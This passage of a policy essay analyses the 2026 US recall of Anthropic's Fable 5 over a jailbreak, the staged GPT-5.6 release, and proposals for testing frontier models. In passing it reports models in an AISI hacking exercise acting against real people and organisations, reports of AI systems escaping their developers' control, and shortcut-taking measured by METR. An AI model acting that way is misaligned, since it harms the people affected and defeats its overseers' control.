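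The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. A user in Paris receives the model's answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. The article considers this argument strained, partly because the department had said that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count. It also finds it odd that the department justified an order covering all foreigners by citing a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China.

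Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible, since a model's answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover remote access. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on them.

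Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have used the model to help fix it.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

According to Axios, the request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to make sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

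The only criterion that became public was vague. A source told Axios the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The classified benchmark was not due until August, and nobody has published the tests or the pass mark officials used instead.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 government-approved organisations received access and that OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI described the approval process as sharing customers' names with the government and getting feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The release followed on 9 July.

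OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rates the model, the strongest in its series, below the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. This means the government restricted a model that OpenAI's policy would have allowed the company to release more widely. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed to complete AISI's Zero Energy range, which suggests that OpenAI's rating was about right. But a model can be dangerous well below that threshold, particularly when a skilled hacker uses it.

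### Comparing the two interventions

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Form | Export-control order | Request |
| Concern | A way round Fable's safeguards | Cyber capability similar to Mythos |
| Length | 19 days without Fable 5 | 13 days of limited access |
| Access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 organisations at first |
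| Means of challenge | Lawsuit | Refusing the request |

The Commerce Department recalled a model worldwide in one evening, while the EU's procedure could take months. The department could not have done so if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

Restricting GPT-5.6 was slower but less disruptive, because no customer had built anything on it yet. Businesses that had connected Fable 5 to their own software had to switch models without notice. If a leading model stays ahead for about eight weeks, Anthropic lost a third of that time for Fable 5, and OpenAI lost most of its GPT-5.6 sales for just under a quarter of it. Users lost less than these shares suggest, since both companies' previous models remained on sale. The restrictions also hurt security, because defenders outside the approved groups couldn't use the new models to find flaws in their own systems.

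The evidence was weak in both cases, for different reasons. With Fable 5, officials seem to have had a real demonstration but no test of whether older models could do the same. That comparison should have taken days at most, and its result was the most useful thing to find out. With GPT-5.6, officials had time to run tests but published no results. Outside evidence did not settle much either. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could work by itself on tasks of about 11 hours if shortcuts counted as failures, and of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The biosecurity group SecureBio recorded its highest scores yet on several expert biology tests, but the public explanation for the delay was almost entirely about hacking.

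Neither review seems to have considered what the models might do without a malicious user. In AISI's July hacking exercise, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both acted against real people and organisations, weeks after Washington cleared them.

The companies had almost no right of appeal. Anthropic could in theory have challenged the export order in court, but the case would probably have outlasted the order. OpenAI had less to challenge because it had received only a request. By its own terms, the June executive order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. An informal request can therefore leave a company with less legal protection than a formal order, especially if the company fears the consequences of refusing.

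OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it is hard to call its agreement entirely voluntary. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI may have cooperated because it expected that to be the quickest way to launch.

### Political favouritism or reasonable caution?

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. Bove describes how the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

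The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that officials weren't simply trying to punish Anthropic. Still, OpenAI got negotiations and a staged launch, while Anthropic got an order on a Friday evening. If Anthropic had first refused a request, as Sacks says, that would explain some of the difference. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much.

Critics with very different views on AI regulation objected to this discretion. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", and Ball described an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer, a long-standing opponent of licensing, saw a "significant escalation in the politicization of AI", but also blamed Anthropic for inviting government control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, went further, saying that Amodei's "fear mongering"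 had brought the order on Anthropic.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard were applied to every company. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but did not want it to become "the long-term default".

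Defenders of the recall argue that officials had to act before they could be sure. An export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast suspension the conservative choice, because it stops the capability from spreading while experts argue about the details. Officials could also reasonably take Amazon's warning seriously, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet.

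This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days. Suppose, for illustration, that each day offline cost $50 million and that a successful attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion. A day's suspension would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of an attack by at least half a percentage point. A reduction that large might have seemed plausible on 12 June, when nobody in government knew how far the jailbreak could go. It became much less plausible once Anthropic showed that weaker models could do the same thing, but the suspension lasted more than two weeks.

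A rule for judging jailbreaks would have helped. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two. A company shouldn't set the score at which the government may recall its product, but the government could adopt a similar scale and set that score itself.

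### What Washington did next

The White House completed the voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ropes & Gray had warned in June that a voluntary scheme can become an expectation if most companies join. After that month's events, a developer of a leading model would take a considerable risk by staying out.

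In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI's new name, CAISSI, uses the new term. The centre's funding and leadership were more serious problems. ABC News put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

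The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The arrangement could give the testers more influence and perhaps more money. But the people who decide whether to hold a model back would also supervise those who produce the evidence. That would make it easier to suppress an inconvenient result, especially now that the centre no longer publishes its research.

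On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The News International reported that Trump had not said what powers the force would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

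As of early December, the federal government still does not appear to have made testing of frontier models mandatory before release. The Commerce Department still has the export rules it used in June and could try to withdraw another model in an evening. But developers can refuse the tests that might help officials decide whether to do so.

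## How can the two models be combined?

Congress could make such tests compulsory and leave the courts to deal with any harm the tests fail to prevent. Several American proposals combine the two models in this way. They differ on who should test a model, whether anyone can block its release, what happens if the tester is late, how much liability remains, and how to stop officials from misusing their power.

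### Four designs

In early June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) reproduces and criticises in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

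Anthropic followed eight days later with a framework for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's. It would cover only those that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. At least one independent evaluator would regularly publish its own review.

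Anthropic says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but offers the details as options. An agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could do so only if:

- a required report or evaluation was missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access; or
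- an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

In one version the agency would have to ask a court for these remedies instead of imposing them itself.

The third design comes from Congress. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office describes it as part of the same project in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

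The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its strictest rules to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months and would cover the company's internal use of models as well as public release. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

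LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

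Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who called the Fable 5 order "baffling", had proposed a more voluntary scheme. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that the government license several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to take part and met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits by people harmed when its customers misused a model. The protection would not cover gross negligence, recklessness or deceit, or harm from the developer's own use of its models.

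The FRONTIER Act includes a similar private market, but it makes verification compulsory for the largest companies and gives the protection from lawsuits to the verifiers. A Fathom staff member writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the earlier draft builds on a model from Fathom, where Ball was a fellow.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act | Ball |
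|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus private auditors | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer, then a licensed verifier for the largest companies | A licensed certifier that the developer chooses |
| Can anyone block release? | No | Yes, if legislators adopt that option | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | No |
| If the tester is late | The developer may release | A missing or rushed evaluation is a violation | Release need not wait for the verifier | The developer may release, but without the shield |
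| Liability | Remains for severe harms | Remains in full | Ordinary law appears to remain for developers | None for most customer misuse |
| Limits on officials | No veto, and a deadline | A fixed list of violations, and the courts | Written findings, expiry dates and court review | Officials license certifiers and don't judge models |

Definitions could matter as much as these powers. Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. SB 53 has much the same gap, which is why it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any loss of control of a frontier model, so it would probably have covered the attack.

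### A warning two days before release

Suppose an evaluator concludes on Monday that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer thinks the evaluator has misread the results, and it still plans to release the model on Wednesday.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could only advise against the release. The developer would have to publish the warning, which might alarm customers and investors. If someone later used the model in an attack, a jury could easily find from the warning that the danger was foreseeable. But a stronger case against the developer does not increase the amount it can pay after a pandemic. Khan calls this the weakest point in the design, because neither disclosure nor liability can undo a catastrophe.

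Anthropic's framework would give an agency grounds to go to court, since an independent evaluation had found a significant risk. A judge could impose a temporary restriction if the danger was imminent. But two days is very little time for this, and the framework doesn't require the evaluator to alert the agency at once. It also refers to the risk that models pose "as deployed", so a developer's lawyer could argue on Tuesday that no violation had happened yet.

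The FRONTIER Act could stop the release if the verifier acted quickly. The verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, so a referral could meet this deadline and still arrive a day after the launch. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the developer first if the danger was too urgent.

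If the verifier thought the risk serious but not imminent, a much slower process would apply. The verifier would have seven days to report that its earlier assessment was out of date. The developer would have another seven days to reply to the verifier, and 21 days from receiving the report to respond to the government. By then the model could have been on sale for almost four weeks. The outcome might depend on how the verifier interpreted "imminent".

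Ball's certifier could threaten to withdraw its certificate, which would expose the developer to lawsuits again. This threat is serious if the likely harm is a series of frauds, but weak if it is a pandemic. The developer might also look for a more lenient certifier. If the developer released the model and kept its certificate, victims could still argue that ignoring such a specific warning was reckless, and they might well win.

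All four designs would handle this case better with a short automatic pause. If a qualified evaluator reported in writing that a model posed one of a few severe dangers, the developer would have to delay release for two weeks while a second team repeated the test. Officials would need a court's permission to extend the pause. If each day of delay costs $50 million and only one warning in ten is right, ten pauses would cost $7 billion and stop one dangerous release. That is worthwhile if the expected harm from that release is more than $7 billion. A model that could help start a pandemic might easily exceed that threshold, but one that helps people write convincing spam would not, so the list of dangers that trigger a pause should be short.

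### When the tester runs out of time

OpenAI's deadline protects companies from an agency that never finishes. But as Khan points out, it also makes the check weakest when CAISI is busiest. Drug approval suggests another problem, since drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had worse safety records than others.

A developer could also exploit the deadline by sending documents late or giving testers an unreliable connection to the model. The law could prevent this by starting the deadline period only when the testers have everything they need. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which seems better than either automatic permission or an indefinite delay. If a late test blocked release indefinitely, an agency could stop a model by doing nothing.

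Anthropic's rule gives the developer a reason to cooperate, because an evaluation without enough time or access counts as a violation. But the evaluator mainly reviews a risk report that the developer publishes every six months, so a new model could come out between reviews. The rule would be stronger if the evaluator had to examine a new model before release whenever it was much more capable than the last one.

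More money would make delays less common. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, several times its current budget, for three years. Khan expects more of such a budget to be spent on salaries for scarce experts and secure facilities for classified work than on computing power. Khan also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private testers for about five frontier developers, when government staff could assess them directly.

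A provision in the draft could have made government testing much less useful. It barred officials from regulating an activity using information that a company had given CAISI about it under CAISI's testing programme. This would have encouraged companies to be open with CAISI. In the virus example, however, CAISI might have had excellent evidence that the model was dangerous and been unable to give it to anyone with the power to act.

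### How approval can weaken liability

A company that has passed an official test will cite it in its defence if it is sued. The jury may decide that the company took reasonable care, or the judge may decide that federal approval overrides state tort law, a doctrine called pre-emption. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on pre-emption in cases about medical products.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The FDA had approved the catheter under its strictest process for medical devices. The US Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Riegel could not sue over the device's design or label, because federal device law bars states from adding their own safety requirements, and a successful lawsuit would in effect add one. Patients could still sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal rules.

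*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but didn't forbid that method. The court ruled six to three that Levine could sue Wyeth, the manufacturer, because the law on prescription drugs had no clause like the one for devices and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.

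Although the FDA had approved both products, the patients' rights to sue differed, mainly because the two statutes were worded differently. An AI law that doesn't address lawsuits would leave judges to work out what Congress meant, possibly years after the first disaster. An AI developer's situation is more like Wyeth's, because the developer can usually tighten its safeguards at any time without permission.

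Under Anthropic's framework, obeying the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption that it had been careful. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that its blueprint doesn't say whether compliance would still count as evidence of due care. CAISI would never approve a model under OpenAI's plan, so developers could not cite its approval in their defence.

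### Should careful developers get a safe harbour?

Ball argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. If someone uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. A court normally asks whether a company could have foreseen the harm, but people can use intelligence for almost anything, so almost any crime is foreseeable. Liability for misuse could then make a developer responsible for much of what goes wrong in society.

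Ball also thinks courts are bad at setting technical standards. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, the first case to reach them may be unusual, and a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. For example, Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had injured someone in the United States, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part in the harm.

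Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches them, compared with 85% under the federal programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries.

A safe harbour could also make developers more honest with their testers, because they would have less reason to fear that a memo recording a risk would later help someone sue them.

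A weakness of the telephone comparison is that phone companies don't listen to calls and block the criminal ones, whereas AI developers already screen requests to the models on their servers and can improve that screening. Ball acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their protection from lawsuits came with a lot of supervision, but Ball's scheme is optional.

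A safe harbour can also remove a developer's reason to take a precaution that the certifier hasn't thought of. Suppose spending an extra $20 million a year on security would cut the annual chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 1% to 0.5%. Society would save an expected $50 million a year. A developer with a 60% chance of having to pay for the attack would save an expected $30 million, so it would buy the extra security. If certification lowered that 60% to 10%, the developer would save only $5 million and would not buy it. The certifier could require the precaution, but the developer is more likely to know that it exists.

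Ball would allow legislators to limit the shield to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. This would keep liability for large accidents whose damages a rich developer could still pay. But the shield would then apply mainly to ordinary harms, where lawsuits work best, and victims of fraud might be able to sue only a criminal who has disappeared. A compensation fund that developers paid for would at least help the victims.

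A narrower reward might work better. A developer that passed a demanding evaluation could get protection from punitive damages, but only for the dangers the evaluation covered. It would lose that protection if it ignored a warning. Victims could still recover their losses, so the developer would still have a reason to prevent them.

The FRONTIER Act protects verifiers far more than this. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because a small testing firm could not survive a lawsuit over a pandemic and might refuse the work. But a merely careless verifier would have little to lose except its licence. The bill requires officials to revoke the licence if a model the verifier assessed turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the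 problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make. This should discourage leniency like that of Gujarat's pollution auditors, though verifiers may respond by reporting every weakness they can think of.

### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights makes every post-release part of a combined system less useful. Khan notes that OpenAI's incident-reporting rules assume the developer can observe its model in use, so they would hardly apply to open models.

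OpenAI's deadline would also be riskier for models with published weights. If CAISI ran out of time on a model that stayed on its developer's servers, it could finish the test a month later and the developer could still fix any problem it found. If the weights had already been published, the results would come too late for that.

Anthropic's framework would judge a model's risk after accounting for its safeguards. An open model should be judged riskier than a closed one with the same abilities, since anyone can train its safeguards away. But the power to restrict models already in use would achieve very little once an open model is released.

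Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification" of the model. If it does, the developer would have to publish a new risk assessment by the time of the release, and officials could order an extra review if the developer was one of the largest companies. However, officials would need to learn of the planned release in time, and the developer could publish its assessment and the weights on the same day.

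Ball worries that liability would treat open developers unfairly. A closed developer can always do more to control its model, so a court that compared the two might find the open developer negligent every time, which would amount to strict liability. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their additional risks, but accepted that this could change.

Ball is right that open models have large benefits, including for researchers and for countries that fear an American cut-off. But it's not clearly unfair to expect more care before a release that can't be undone. In the approval-gate formula, a recall prevents almost none of the loss once the weights are public, so the case for testing first is strongest here. A reasonable rule would let developers publish weights freely below a threshold of dangerous capability. Above it, they would have to wait for the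 test to finish, even if the tester was late. In the meantime, they could offer the model through their own servers, which would also show how people try to misuse it.

A strict rule might leave Americans using Chinese open models instead of domestic ones. This weakens the case for restricting an American model that is no more dangerous than those already available, but not the case for restricting one that is well ahead of them.

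### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow the rules they propose, so they have an obvious interest in the details. Critics say that large companies welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. If evaluations and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 2% of the budget of a start-up that spends $1 billion on research and has no sales. A delay also hurts a start-up more if it has only one product.

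Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it joins the frontier. OpenAI's blueprint says it should not lock today's industry structure into law, but it doesn't specify the threshold or who would pay. Khan is more worried about measurement, because CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it was testing, and whoever defines a dangerous score greatly influences what the law means in practice.

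OpenAI would also gain from its proposal to override state laws on the same risks. The FRONTIER Act would also override these laws, and ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the override would start immediately while the private verification market would take years to build. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. The gap could easily last 18 months. The override in the June draft would have lasted three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but ARI says the new one never expires. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system was working. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

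Parts of both companies' plans would be expensive for them. Anthropic wants fines that rise with worldwide revenue, and neither company asks for blanket immunity. A plan designed only to keep rivals out would probably have included more protection from lawsuits, although none of this proves that the companies' motives are pure.

Liability deters small companies least, and the FRONTIER Act's requirement for a verifier would apply to very few companies. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it covers only a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups. If a start-up with $50 million trained a model that could help make a virus, neither a verifier nor the threat of a lawsuit would do much to restrain it. The commerce secretary could still issue an emergency order, but only if someone noticed the danger and the model was above the bill's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

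That threshold may become less useful quickly. Ball estimated that the efficiency of AI algorithms was improving by around 400% a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a fifth as many next year, and a model with that ability could fall outside the law. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it leaves some dangerous models uncovered. Anthropic suggests eventually using a threshold based on what models can do.

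Paying for small developers' tests would be a fairer way to help them. A quick, free government screening could clear most of their models, and only those that showed signs of severe danger would need a full evaluation. A levy on larger companies could cover the cost.

### Could the state misuse its power over models?

Some opponents worry more about politics than cost. A government that can block a model for being dangerous might also block one for criticising the president, or delay one from a company that supported the other party. Ball would avoid a central regulator because every interest group would lobby it, including professions that want to stop AI from competing with them. With several private certifiers instead, a developer that thought one was biased could go to another. But it could also leave a strict certifier for a lenient one, which is the problem outside testing is supposed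 to solve.

Anthropic would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on officials' own view of a model's risk. It would also require equal treatment for equally capable models and quick access to a court. These limits would make favouritism harder, but they would also prevent the government from blocking a dangerous model using secret evidence that an intelligence agency had and the independent evaluator did not. Letting government staff with security clearance act as an evaluator, which Anthropic also supports, would solve much of this problem.

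The federal government could still restrict AI models if a new law were rejected. In June 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew two models using export rules that Congress had not written for that purpose. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its letter. Officials could still avoid these rules by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as espionage.

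The bill's safeguards may also work too slowly to protect the company. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for eight weeks, a 45-day provisional order would use up about 80% of that time, even if a judge later ruled against the secretary. A first order of seven or ten days, which only a court could extend, would give officials time to check an alarming result without letting them ruin a launch on suspicion alone.
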